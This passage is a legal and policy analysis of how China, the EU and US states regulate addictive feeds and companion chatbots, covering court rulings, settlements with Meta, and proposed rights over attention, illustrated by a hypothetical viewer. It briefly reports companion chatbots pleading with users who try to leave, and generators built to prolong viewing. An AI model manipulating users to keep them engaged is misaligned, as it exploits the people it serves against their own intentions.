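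Article 8 is broad enough to cover much engagement optimisation, but Chinese companies evidently don't read it that way. Kuaishou's engineers published "mutual stickiness" as an aim of their recommender, which they probably would not have done if they had thought it illegal. The maximum fine under the provisions is only 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, though the authorities can order a service to suspend updates, which would cost a large platform much more.

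The rule's breadth also gives the state a lot of discretion. The same provisions require companies to promote "mainstream" values and register influential algorithms with the regulator, so the authorities that police addiction also shape what the feeds recommend. The EU's longer tests are harder to satisfy, but a company can use them to contest a decision in court.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Services would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would also have to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave, including those who typed a keyword to stop.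 This rule seems meant to prevent the pleading that the farewell audit found in most companion apps.

A company can easily avoid a ban on design goals if its documents mention only usefulness and retention. The rules on reminders and exits are easier to enforce because an inspector can test them by using the app. Unlike the EU's proposed off switch, they also don't require users to act before they need the protection.

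The draft went further and required providers to recognise users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotion or addiction. This could help people who would never open a settings menu. But it would also oblige companies to monitor the same states of mind that a system would have to track to manipulate users.

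## Feed laws, lawsuits and free speech in the United States

American states have regulated feeds more bluntly than the EU. New York and California bar services from showing a personalised feed to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent, and neither state has to prove that the feed is compulsive. Dozens of states have also sued Meta, and families and school districts have filed thousands of suits against Meta and its rivals. The companies' two main defences are a federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post and the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech.

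### What the law calls an addictive feed

California's legislature passed SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, in 2024. It defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or prioritises users' posts and videos based "in whole or in part" on information that the viewer provided or that is associated with the viewer or their device. The exceptions that federal judge Edward Davila (2026) lists in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* include search results, private messages and posts the viewer expressly requested, individually or by choosing a creator. A teenager can therefore still have a feed of the accounts she follows, with the newest posts first.

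New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, uses a similar definition. The state's July 2026 rules cover platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. The Tribune's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape* reports that the Act also stops platforms from sending minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. Dragomir's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline* gives the maximum penalty as $5,000 per violation.

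| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive feeds for under-18s | Only with a parent's consent | Only with a parent's consent |
| Default time limit on such feeds | None in the final rules' main provisions | One hour a day, which a parent can change |
| Night-time notifications | Only with a parent's consent | Similar rule, but a court has blocked it |
| Start date | 25 January 2027 | Enforceable now for known minors; age checks from 1 January 2027 |

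Neither definition mentions engagement. Suppose one feed ranks videos by how long people everywhere watch them. Another ranks them by how much a 15-year-old is likely to value them, based on a weekly survey of which videos she was glad to have seen. The first could be very hard to stop watching, but both laws allow it because it uses no information about her. The second is designed around her endorsed preferences, yet it would probably count as addictive unless her answers amounted to express requests. The test is crude, but an inspector only has to find out what data the ranking uses, and nobody has to decide how much use is compulsive.

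Both definitions also cover only media that users generate or share, so they would seem to exclude a chatbot's replies and a feed of videos that the company's own software made for each viewer. Neither law restricts the feeds that adults see.

### What the courts have left of SB 976

Courts have blocked parts of California's law. Davila blocked its limits on notifications in 2024, and the state didn't appeal. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a rule against showing minors how many likes a post has received. Nelson (2025) wrote in the court's opinion, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, that the rule depended on what a platform told its users. A platform could show a teenager the post, and presumably mention that others had reacted to it, but could not say how many had liked it. The court let stand another rule, which makes minors' accounts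 private by default so that only their contacts can see their posts.

The ban on personalised feeds has survived so far. The trade association NetChoice challenged it on behalf of members that include Google and Meta, but the Ninth Circuit held that a court would have to examine each company's algorithm separately. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) cites that ruling as its reason for suing separately. Google and TikTok also sued. On 5 August 2026 Davila refused to block the ban, and later that month he refused to suspend it during the companies' appeal, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that the companies have asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene. California filed its reply in early October.

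The ban now covers only users a company knows to be minors. From January it will cover everyone the company hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult. The California Department of Justice (2026) proposed rules for this in May. NetChoice objects that age checks will mean mass collection of sensitive data from adults and children, and that the law usurps the role of parents. The data objection is stronger, since a parent who disagrees with the state can consent to the feed. New York's rules partly address the privacy problem by requiring at least one way to prove age without a government ID.

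### Companion chatbots

Both states also regulate companion chatbots, but lightly. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to tell users that they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. Both laws require services to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

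As enacted, neither law bans tactics for prolonging a conversation. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement. The three-hour reminders won't do much about the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues found when users said goodbye, because the most effective of those pleas kept people for less than two minutes. Participants in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged only a few minutes a day, so few of them would have seen a reminder.

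SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, without waiting for the attorney general to act.

### Suing over design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so a girl who developed an eating disorder after watching other users' dieting videos would probably lose a case against Instagram over those videos. Plaintiffs therefore sue over the platforms' own choices. They argue that companies designed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll carelessly, or failed to warn people about them, and that these features cause compulsive use regardless of what the videos show.

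The companies can argue that any harm must come from the posts, since nobody scrolls compulsively through an empty feed. But a notification at two in the morning can wake a child whatever its wording, so this is a poor answer to complaints about notifications. It works better against complaints about ranking, because choosing which posts to show is close to what a publisher does. Even so, a California judge tentatively refused in February 2026 to dismiss the state's claim that TikTok uses algorithms to keep young people scrolling for profit. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that she did not think Section 230 gave the company immunity.

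Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports that in August the Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction suits proceed without ruling on Section 230. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court held that it had no jurisdiction at this stage because the statute is a defence to liability and gives no immunity from a lawsuit. A company may therefore have to go through a full trial, with its internal documents shown in court, before an appeals court considers this defence.

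School districts' lawsuits have had mixed results. The first district chosen for a trial settled with all the companies. But in November a California appeals court declined to revive four other districts' negligence and nuisance claims, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, brought the first personal case to reach a jury. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the apps' design had made her use them compulsively and worsened her depression. Jurors in Los Angeles saw internal company documents and heard Mark Zuckerberg testify. Meta blamed her troubles on her home life, and YouTube argued that it was more like television than a social network.

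On 25 March 2026 the jury found by 10 votes to 2 that both companies had been negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct. The companies asked the trial judge to void the verdict. She refused, and they appealed in July.

The verdict is weaker evidence about feeds in general than the headlines suggested. Jurors in a civil case decide what is more likely than not, and in California only nine of the twelve need to agree. The jury didn't have to find that the apps were the only cause of K.G.M.'s problems, or that the same features harm a typical user. It also didn't have to separate the harm caused by ranking from the harm caused by autoplay or notifications. Because the verdict concerned one person, it is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments.

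The award matters more as a guide to what other cases might cost. If all 2,400 suits before the federal courts ended with a similar award, the total would be $14.4 billion. Many would fail or bring in less, and K.G.M.'s verdict doesn't bind any other jury. The companies have also avoided most further verdicts since then. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases came up for trial either settled or dropped their claims.

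A second trial began in Los Angeles in late October with two plaintiffs, S.J. and K.D.B., who say they started using YouTube as early as age 3. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. just after jury selection began, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. Each settlement means one fewer case in which an appeals court might decide whether plaintiffs can hold a company liable for how it ranks content.

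### New Mexico's verdict

A New Mexico jury also found against Meta in March and imposed a penalty of $375 million. Much of the state's case had nothing to do with compulsive scrolling, though reports often pair the verdict with K.G.M.'s. The state accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps and of knowingly damaging children's mental health. Jurors found thousands of violations, and each counted separately towards the penalty, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The sum therefore reflects the number of violations and isn't an estimate of the harm that addictive design caused.

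In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people. He also required warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. That averages three hours a day, but a monthly limit would still let a teenager spend ten hours on the apps in one day. Meta disagrees with the verdict. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case, over what it had told Facebook users about its privacy practices and its handling of hate speech. Meta says it will appeal.

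### What Meta agreed to change

The largest case, brought by states against Meta, ended in a settlement. In June 2026 the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's attempt to defeat the states' claims without a trial. Four of the states that had sued in 2023 went to trial in Oakland on 18 August, and in the second week Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately. Florida's attorney general refused to join, calling the terms too weak.

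The reported figure of $17 billion is a maximum. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more only if other major companies adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). With Texas included, the guaranteed part is about $12.7 billion and the conditional part $5.3 billion. Scientific American adds that TikTok and YouTube would also have to match the $5.3 billion. The $12.1 billion equals about 18 days of Meta's revenue at its April to June 2026 rate.

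Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) considers the design terms more important than the money, partly because limits built into the product don't depend on a teenager or parent finding a setting. Some of these limits would also tighten if Meta's competitors accepted similar terms:

| For users under 18 | Meta alone | If other platforms agree |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
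| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can lift it or the overnight block. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the other changes. By default, Meta will not send teenagers notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. or during school hours. It will remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, strengthen its age checks and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It must also offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised.

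Some critics see the link to competitors as a way for Meta to drag its rivals into the same restrictions, and it plainly is. It also addresses a real problem, because a 15-year-old who reaches her limit on Instagram can immediately open TikTok. In the 2020 election experiment, people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps.

The settlement does much less about ranking. Teenagers get the personalised feed unless they choose a non-personalised one, whereas SB 976 bars the personalised feed unless a parent consents. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that more is needed to address the data practices behind the harm. The listed terms would not stop Meta from filling a teenager's two hours with the content most likely to bring her back the next day.

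The settlement does, however, restrict like counts for under-18s. California's attorney general describes a ban on showing them, while JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes hiding them as a default. Either way, Meta has accepted a restriction much like the one that the Ninth Circuit stopped California from imposing by statute, which a company can do even though the government may not be able to require it.

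If Rogers approves the federal agreement, courts will be able to enforce it, and most obligations will last ten years. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and systems and report to a committee of attorneys general. Meta admits no wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts keep their own claims, but they can't sue Meta for breaking the settlement.

### Whether ranking is speech

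The First Amendment protects a newspaper editor's choice of what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted content moderation, the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to Facebook and YouTube. It reasoned that a platform expresses a view about which messages belong on its site when it removes or demotes racist posts under its own written standards.

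The Court didn't decide whether free speech protection covers a feed when nobody at the company holds a view about what it shows. In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked about a feed that automatically gives each user whatever the algorithm predicts the user will like.

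Drawing on these remarks, the Ninth Circuit treated expressiveness as a matter of degree. Nelson writes that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, while one that only gives users what they appear to want probably isn't. Oddly, this means X's older ranking system, which used features engineers designed by hand, might get more protection than its replacement, which relies more on prediction.

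Davila applied the test to Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Each company told him that its feed conveys a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". He replied that software, not the company, determines what counts as interesting, by making predictions from each user's history. He called the result "merely a mirror" of the user's own perceived interests. A feed full of cat videos doesn't mean that YouTube's leaders have an opinion about cats. By contrast, a ban on hate speech reflects a moral judgement, and SB 976 leaves the companies free to enforce such bans.

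### Editors, mirrors and slot machines

Davila's reasoning is easiest to challenge where it separates moderation from personalisation. The companies told him that the two are intertwined, and some of the ranking formulas that have become public support this. When Facebook began to favour "meaningful" interactions in 2018, for example, it built a judgement about what is good for people into the personalised score. Davila answers that one expressive decision doesn't make the whole feed expressive. SB 976 would also allow a company to promote posts that start conversations, as long as it didn't use a 14-year-old's history to guess which ones she would comment on.

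The companies can also argue that giving people what interests them is an editorial policy. A magazine editor who puts a royal wedding on the cover because the sales figures favour it is still an editor, even if the subject doesn't interest her. On this view, Davila has protected only editors whose choices reflect their own convictions.

California's best reply is that the editor has seen the cover, whereas nobody at TikTok has seen the sequence of videos a particular teenager will watch tonight, or chosen it for its message. EPIC (2026), which supported the state in court, describes engagement features as a choice companies made regardless of content. In a brief that Davila quotes, the group argued that these systems are "designed to evaluate users, not messages". That is partly out of date, since recommenders such as Kuaishou's now represent a video's topic and style in detail. But software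 can recognise that a video is about dieting without the company expressing a view on diets.

The companies also rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug marketers from using data on what individual doctors prescribed. They argue that platforms, like marketers, may use personal data to tailor their speech. Davila's distinction between the two is persuasive. The drug salesman used data to make an existing message, to prescribe this drug, more effective, whereas a feed has no message until the data supply one. The same distinction suggests that a targeted advertisement, which does have a message, could receive more protection than the feed around it.

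Teenagers also have a right to receive information. Davila thought SB 976 respected it because minors can still search for anything on the platforms. This is probably the least convincing part of his order. YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and a boy who would love films about restoring old clocks can't search for them if he doesn't know they exist. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, the First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert (2026) regards the ruling as a setback for both the platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The loss is smaller than it might be, since minors can still follow creators and parents can consent.

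Comparing feeds to a mirror also fits poorly with the reason for the law, since feeds that only reflected teenagers' interests would be less worrying. The experiments suggest that feeds do more than reflect interests. Twitter's ranking chose political posts that users liked less than the newest ones, and switching on X's algorithm changed some people's opinions. Evidence of manipulation doesn't by itself make a feed speech, although the companies might argue that a feed with such a slant must express something. A system can influence people without expressing anything to them, as a slot machine does.

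### If the Ninth Circuit disagrees with Davila

Davila ruled only on whether to block the law while the case continues, and he noted that further evidence could change the outcome. Even if a higher court decides that personalised feeds are speech, SB 976 could survive. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the government must show that it chose the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. Most such laws fail. The rule on likes failed because the Ninth Circuit thought California could have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families instead.

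Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which bars them from restricting substantially more speech than necessary. Nelson's opinion rejected NetChoice's arguments that SB 976 as a whole depends on content, so the feed ban would probably get this easier test. The rule on private accounts passed it without experimental evidence, because the court found it logical that children would spend less time on the apps if they couldn't seek approval from a worldwide audience.

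California could offer better evidence than that for limiting personalised feeds. In the 2020 election experiments, people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds were chronological. They spent some of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube, but SB 976 applies to those apps too, so teenagers would have fewer personalised feeds to switch to. The companies could point out that the participants were adults and that the chronological feeds also contained more untrustworthy content. They could also argue that less time on an app does not necessarily mean better mental health, and that California's legislature set out to prevent harm to mental health.

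## Proposed rights over attention and thought

European and American rules on feeds mostly concern design features, personal data or children. Some legal scholars and philosophers would protect attention or thought itself, for adults as well as children. They disagree about what the wrong is, and applying their proposals to the same case shows how they differ.

Martin, a hypothetical 40-year-old bus mechanic, uses a free app that generates short videos for him alone. The app records how long he watches each video and designs the next one to keep him watching. He means to watch for 20 minutes after dinner but usually watches for two hours, which adds up to about 50 unintended hours in a 30-day month. The videos contain nothing false or illegal. He agreed to personalisation when he signed up, and he can close the app at any time. Kuaishou's system is the nearest published example, but it generates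 advertisements, and many people may see the same advertisement.

### A right to attention

*The Right to Attention* (Tran, 2016) proposes a broad right over attention. Tran argues that attention is each person's property and part of their dignity. The right would let people refuse demands for their attention and be free of unwanted ads and spam. It would apply against governments as well as companies, and one of Tran's examples is a state that makes pregnant women undergo ultrasounds. Tran wants legislatures to create the right by statute or, failing that, courts to recognise it under the US Constitution.

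The argument that attention is property is weak. Tran reasons that attention is a property right because it is valuable and becoming more so. Newman (2026) replies in *Attention Capitalism* that clean air is also valuable, yet nobody owns it.

A better argument starts from the right to bodily integrity. If people have that right because they should control their own lives, they should also have a right against serious interference with their minds, since brainwashing someone takes away that control just as pushing them onto a railway track does. Attention shapes what a person perceives, remembers and does, so a right that protected the mind but not attention would protect very little. But this argument supports only a right against significant interference without consent, and whether Martin consented is disputed.

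Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Right to Attention in an Age of Distraction* (2017) helps to locate the dispute. It divides the right into four parts, following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld:

| Part | Meaning | For Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | He may direct his attention as he sees fit | He may watch for two hours |
| Claim | Others must not hijack his attention | The app may be breaching this duty |
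| Power | He can waive the claim | He may have done so by signing up |
| Immunity | Nobody else can waive it for him | The app can't treat an advertiser's consent as his |

If Martin can permanently waive the right with one tap on "agree", it gives him no protection. If he can't waive it at all, he loses the freedom to spend an evening watching videos. A workable right would need something in between, such as a waiver that covers only the 20 minutes he asked for and that he then has to renew.

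American law may already contain a limited right to attention. *“Quiet” Enjoyment* (Caputo, 2025) argues that courts have implicitly recognised one since the early twentieth century, in cases about property and free speech. Newman accepts that landowners have a narrow right, which they can enforce by suing for nuisance. But those cases mostly involved loud noises that nobody had agreed to hear, whereas app users have at least formally consented.

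Other rules protect the attention a task requires. Exam candidates must not distract one another, and a driver may listen to the radio but not watch a film. Rules like these would not help Martin, because he has no task for the law to protect when he is on his sofa.

### Attentional privacy

The right proposed in *The Right to Attentional Privacy* (Puri, 2021) fits Martin's situation more closely. As a negative liberty, it protects people from intrusive technology, such as an ad that interrupts their reading, and as a positive liberty, it protects them from immersive, persuasive and addictive technology. Martin's complaint falls under the positive liberty because nothing interrupted him.

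Individuals would hold this right mainly against large technology companies. Puri objects in particular to the "hypernudge", a prompt that software personalises using data about the individual, and to the use of supernormal stimuli to direct attention towards advertising. The justification comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a right exists when someone's interest is important enough to place others under a duty. For the positive side of the right, a fitting remedy might be an order to build in stopping points, since damages for time already lost wouldn't prevent further loss.

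The proposal relies on the claim that these techniques undermine autonomy, but the evidence for that is limited. Researchers have rarely tested hypernudges in practice, and ordinary nudges have had weaker effects in the field than in laboratory experiments. Nobody has shown that generated videos are supernormal stimuli for people. Martin's record might be better evidence than any general theory of supernormal stimuli, because it compares what he intended with what he did.

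### Attention markets and competition law

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, treats attention as a resource that the law overlooks. In *Blind Spot* (2019), he calls firms such as Facebook "attention brokers" because they attract attention and resell it to advertisers. Competition law usually assumes that customers pay with money. If two free apps merge and then show twice as many ads, the price is still zero, so a regulator who looks only at prices will miss the harm.

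Wu's second concern is "attentional theft", the taking of people's time and attention without their consent. Big Medium quotes his example of television screens on petrol pumps, where the screen company's chief executive boasted that customers are "tied to that screen with an 8-foot rubber hose". Wu proposes that competition authorities consider attention when they review mergers, and that consumer law protect captive audiences. Neither proposal depends on a new individual right. Martin isn't captive in this sense, since he opened the app himself and can leave.

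More competition might not help users. Newman argues that rival firms have a growing incentive to bombard people, and that some advertisers prefer tired customers. He cites a field study in which car buyers worn down by a huge number of options spent over a thousand dollars more than others. In *Regulating the Attention Economy*, Mariani (2026) also rejects competition as the guiding aim and would judge attention markets by users' autonomy.

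Newman prefers limits and taxes to rights. Britain restricts some television channels to seven minutes of advertising an hour, or 11.67% of the time, and he suggests that a similar rule could limit ads to 11.67% of a screen. He would also tax the sale of attention, and thinks the rate should probably be considerably higher than state sales taxes, which run from 2.9% to 7.25% in the states that have them. He notes that taxes make up about 37% of the price of cigarettes. Maryland, the only state with a tax on digital advertising, charges the largest firms 10%.

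These measures don't require anyone to prove manipulation, but they would affect Martin's app only indirectly. If the app paid a 10% tax on advertising revenue, it would still keep 90% of the ad revenue from each extra hour of viewing. A subscription version without ads would avoid both the tax and the limit on ads. A fixed limit on viewing time would affect the app directly, but a limit of 30 minutes a day would also stop the retired man who happily watches chess videos for four hours.

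### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries, already guarantees everyone freedom of thought. The right applies against states, which also have a duty to protect people from companies. In *Freedom of Thought*, Alegre and Shull rank the right with the bans on torture and slavery because no emergency or public benefit can justify a breach.

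According to Prospect's review of her book, the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre divides the right into three parts. People must be able to keep their thoughts private, form them without being manipulated, and hold them without being punished. The second part could cover a feed that shapes its users' politics. Martin's app takes up his evenings, but it hasn't obviously changed what he believes.

The right could still protect Martin if free thought depends on control over attention. The Prindle Institute (2023) illustrates the connection with Kurt Vonnegut's story "Harrison Bergeron", in which the authorities make a gifted man wear an earpiece that regularly blasts noise to stop him from concentrating. He can't think, even though no law forbids him any thought. The story makes the connection convincingly, but Martin's situation is different because he can put down his phone, while Bergeron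 can't take out his earpiece.

Another legal route is Article 19(1) of the same treaty, which protects the right to hold opinions without interference. *Losing the Freedom to Be Human* examines how it might apply to the business models of companies such as Facebook and Google. Courts have given little guidance on this right because most lawyers assumed that nobody could violate it.

Critics of these proposed rights think the meaning of "thought" is too unsettled. An article in The Psychologist points out that lawyers still have to decide what counts as thought and what violates it. Lawyers usually place thought inside the head, in the *forum internum*. In an interview with Nautilus, a researcher objects that people do much of their thinking outside their heads, so protecting only the inner world "would abandon more than it would save". On a wider reading, a person's notes and searches might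 count as thought too.

The right to freedom of thought is hard to interpret broadly because it is absolute. Governments can restrict free speech for good reasons, so courts can define speech broadly and then weigh those reasons. An absolute right doesn't allow this weighing, so if every influence on thought were a potential breach, courts would have to ban ordinary advertising or find that it doesn't influence thought. They will therefore probably keep the right narrow, and an app that only wastes time is likely to fall outside it.

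### Cognitive liberty and mental integrity

Advances in brain technology led to another group of proposals. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They define cognitive liberty as the freedom to use or refuse technology that alters one's mind. Everyone would hold these four rights against both states and private parties.

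They set three conditions for a threat to mental integrity. Someone must directly access and manipulate a person's neural signals, do so without informed consent, and cause physical or psychological harm. A hacked brain implant could meet all three. Martin's app fails the first condition because it reaches his brain only through his eyes and ears, as a novel does. The app might make him more miserable than a faulty implant would, so a test based on how an influence enters the brain can miss serious harm.

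Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, defines cognitive liberty more broadly in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. She would establish it largely by updating how international bodies interpret existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. Her version can cover media as well as implants, but she would reserve it for attempts to override people's will by making it exceedingly hard to act on their own desires, with the intention of causing actual harm. Martin's case may meet the first condition, but it meets the second only if the company intended to harm him, and the company almost certainly just wanted him to keep watching.

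### What governments have adopted

Chile was the first country to write protection of this kind into its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then sued Emotiv, an American company whose headset had recorded his brain activity. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. The judgment shows that a court can enforce such a right against a company. But the case concerned stored brain data, whereas Martin's app has only his viewing history.

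International bodies have adopted non-binding texts. In February 2019 the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, issued a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithms. The ministers warned that personalised persuasion below the level of awareness could affect people's ability to form opinions and make independent decisions. Their warning describes apps like Martin's better than the Chilean amendment does, but they gave him no remedy and called for public debate about where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins.

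UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It defines neural data as a category that needs protection, and its concerns include marketing to people while they sleep. It mostly doesn't cover ordinary video apps, because it focuses on technology that measures or alters the nervous system.

The European Parliament came closer to addressing Martin's problem in December 2023, when it called for a digital "right not to be disturbed" (Petrie-Flom Center, 2025). Services would have to leave attention-seeking features off until users turned them on. The resolution didn't create the right, and the Commission later chose instead to give adults an option to turn the features off. Mbioh (2025), in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, supports proportionate rules of this kind but thinks regulators blame autoplay and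 notifications too readily and neglect personal and social causes of compulsive use. If Martin watches because he dreads going to bed alone, having these features off by default may save him little time.

### Duties of loyalty

Under a duty of loyalty, Martin would have to prove less about his own mind. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty to the people who rely on them, and may not profit at those people's expense. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog discuss extending it to companies that hold people's data and control what they see online.

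In *Against Engagement*, Richards and Hartzog (2024) propose making it a legal wrong for a company to use personal data or product design to affect how much people use its service, if the method is unfair, deceptive or abusive. The rule could also cover open attempts to raise engagement, not only hidden ones. Regulators could enforce it through consumer, privacy or gambling law, and in some cases ban a technique outright.

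Martin's app clearly processes data to influence how long he watches. It didn't deceive him, so he would have to argue that it was unfair or abusive. Under the American federal test, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The company would say that he could have closed the app and that he got free videos. He has a better argument that the app was abusive, a term Richards and Hartzog use for practices that interfere with a person's ability to make rational decisions. Evidence that viewers regularly stay six times as long as they intend would support that claim, though he would still have to show that the design caused this.

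The meaning of loyalty is also unsettled. If it means obedience, the app should help Martin stop after 20 minutes, because that is what he wants. If it means acting in his best interests, the company might have to decide whether he would be better off asleep or needs the entertainment after a bad day. Obedience is the safer rule for adults because the company must ask people what they want instead of deciding what is good for them.

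The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders. A company that earns money from attention can't easily serve both shareholders and users when users would be better off watching less. A statute could settle which duty comes first, just as directors must obey pollution laws that reduce profits. But if most of the revenue came from unwanted viewing, a duty to users would effectively ban the business model, and lawmakers should say so openly.

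### A label for addictive systems

In *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) propose regulating products like Martin's app as a class. They argue that generators will soon respond to a viewer within seconds, and that companies paid for engagement will use them to create "digital heroin". They want governments to label some products "designated addictive systems", with oversight similar to controls on addictive substances, especially for minors. They also call for audits, features that slow use down, and age-based protections.

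A regulator would hold the power, and Martin would gain no new right to sue. The company would have to comply even if no one had proved that the app had harmed him in particular. This could help people who don't notice a problem or can't afford a lawyer.

But this is a position paper, and its central claim is a prediction. The system would need more than faster generation to identify what holds Martin's attention. Medicine has also not settled whether generative AI is addictive. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) reports that it is not formally recognised as such and that some researchers prefer the term "problematic use".

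The comparison with heroin therefore assumes what the regulator would need to find out. A better basis for the label would be an experiment that gave some users the individual generator and others an ordinary feed, then measured how far users in each group exceeded their planned use. The label would also need to be backed by restrictions, since Newman doubts that telling people how long they have spent on an app does much.

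### The main objections

A right over attention could make every distraction a legal wrong. Philosophical Disquisitions answers this objection by comparing the right to the law of battery, which forbids unwanted force but ignores everyday bumps in a crowd. Loud clothes and newspaper headlines would likewise not violate the right. The comparison works less well for Martin, because no single video seriously harms him and the loss builds up over months. Nuisance law is a closer model, because a court can consider how often a neighbour makes a noise and for how long.

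Some critics also find the proposals paternalistic, because a judge or regulator would decide whether an adult had spent their time badly. This objection has force against fixed viewing limits, but much less against rules that require a company to follow the user's own instructions. Under those rules, someone who set no limit and watched for four hours would have no grounds for complaint. Most participants in the trial of daily limits set and kept limits without being paid to, so helping people to stop can mean respecting their choices.

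Free expression is a harder problem. Tran replies that a right to speak doesn't include a right to make others listen. That works against the advertiser on the petrol pump, but Martin chose to watch, and the company could argue that a court order would restrict both its speech and his access to it. Newman expects a conflict between attention rights and speech rights to end in a stalemate or a win for speech, given how American courts treat the First Amendment. Rules about when and how a service operates are more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than rules about what its videos show. A required pause every 20 minutes, for example, would still let Martin watch anything.

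Nobody has drawn a clear line between persuasion and manipulation, as the Council of Europe's ministers conceded. The law often works without clear lines, for instance when juries decide whether a driver was careless. But companies need to know in advance what they may build, and an absolute right with unclear limits would be especially risky for them. Richards and Hartzog partly avoid this problem because their test also covers open influence, though someone still has to decide when influence becomes unfair.

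Existing law may also make the new rights redundant. Philosophical Disquisitions gives this objection the most support, since privacy, freedom of conscience and the rules on fraud and coercion already provide much of the same protection. *Attention Is All You Need*, an article in a student law journal, argues instead that American law can punish lies and limit surveillance but has no framework for judging how digital systems shape perception.

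Whether a separate right would help Martin depends on where he lives. In the EU, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would let him switch off addictive features and could cover manipulative ones, so a separate right might add little. In California or New York, the laws on addictive feeds would not help him, because he is over 18 and his videos come from the company's own software. He could try suing for unfair practices or negligent design, but he would have to show that the design caused his losses and that he couldn't reasonably have closed the app. A duty to follow his own instructions would help him most in these states, because he would need to prove only that he had asked to stop at 20 minutes and that the app kept showing him videos.
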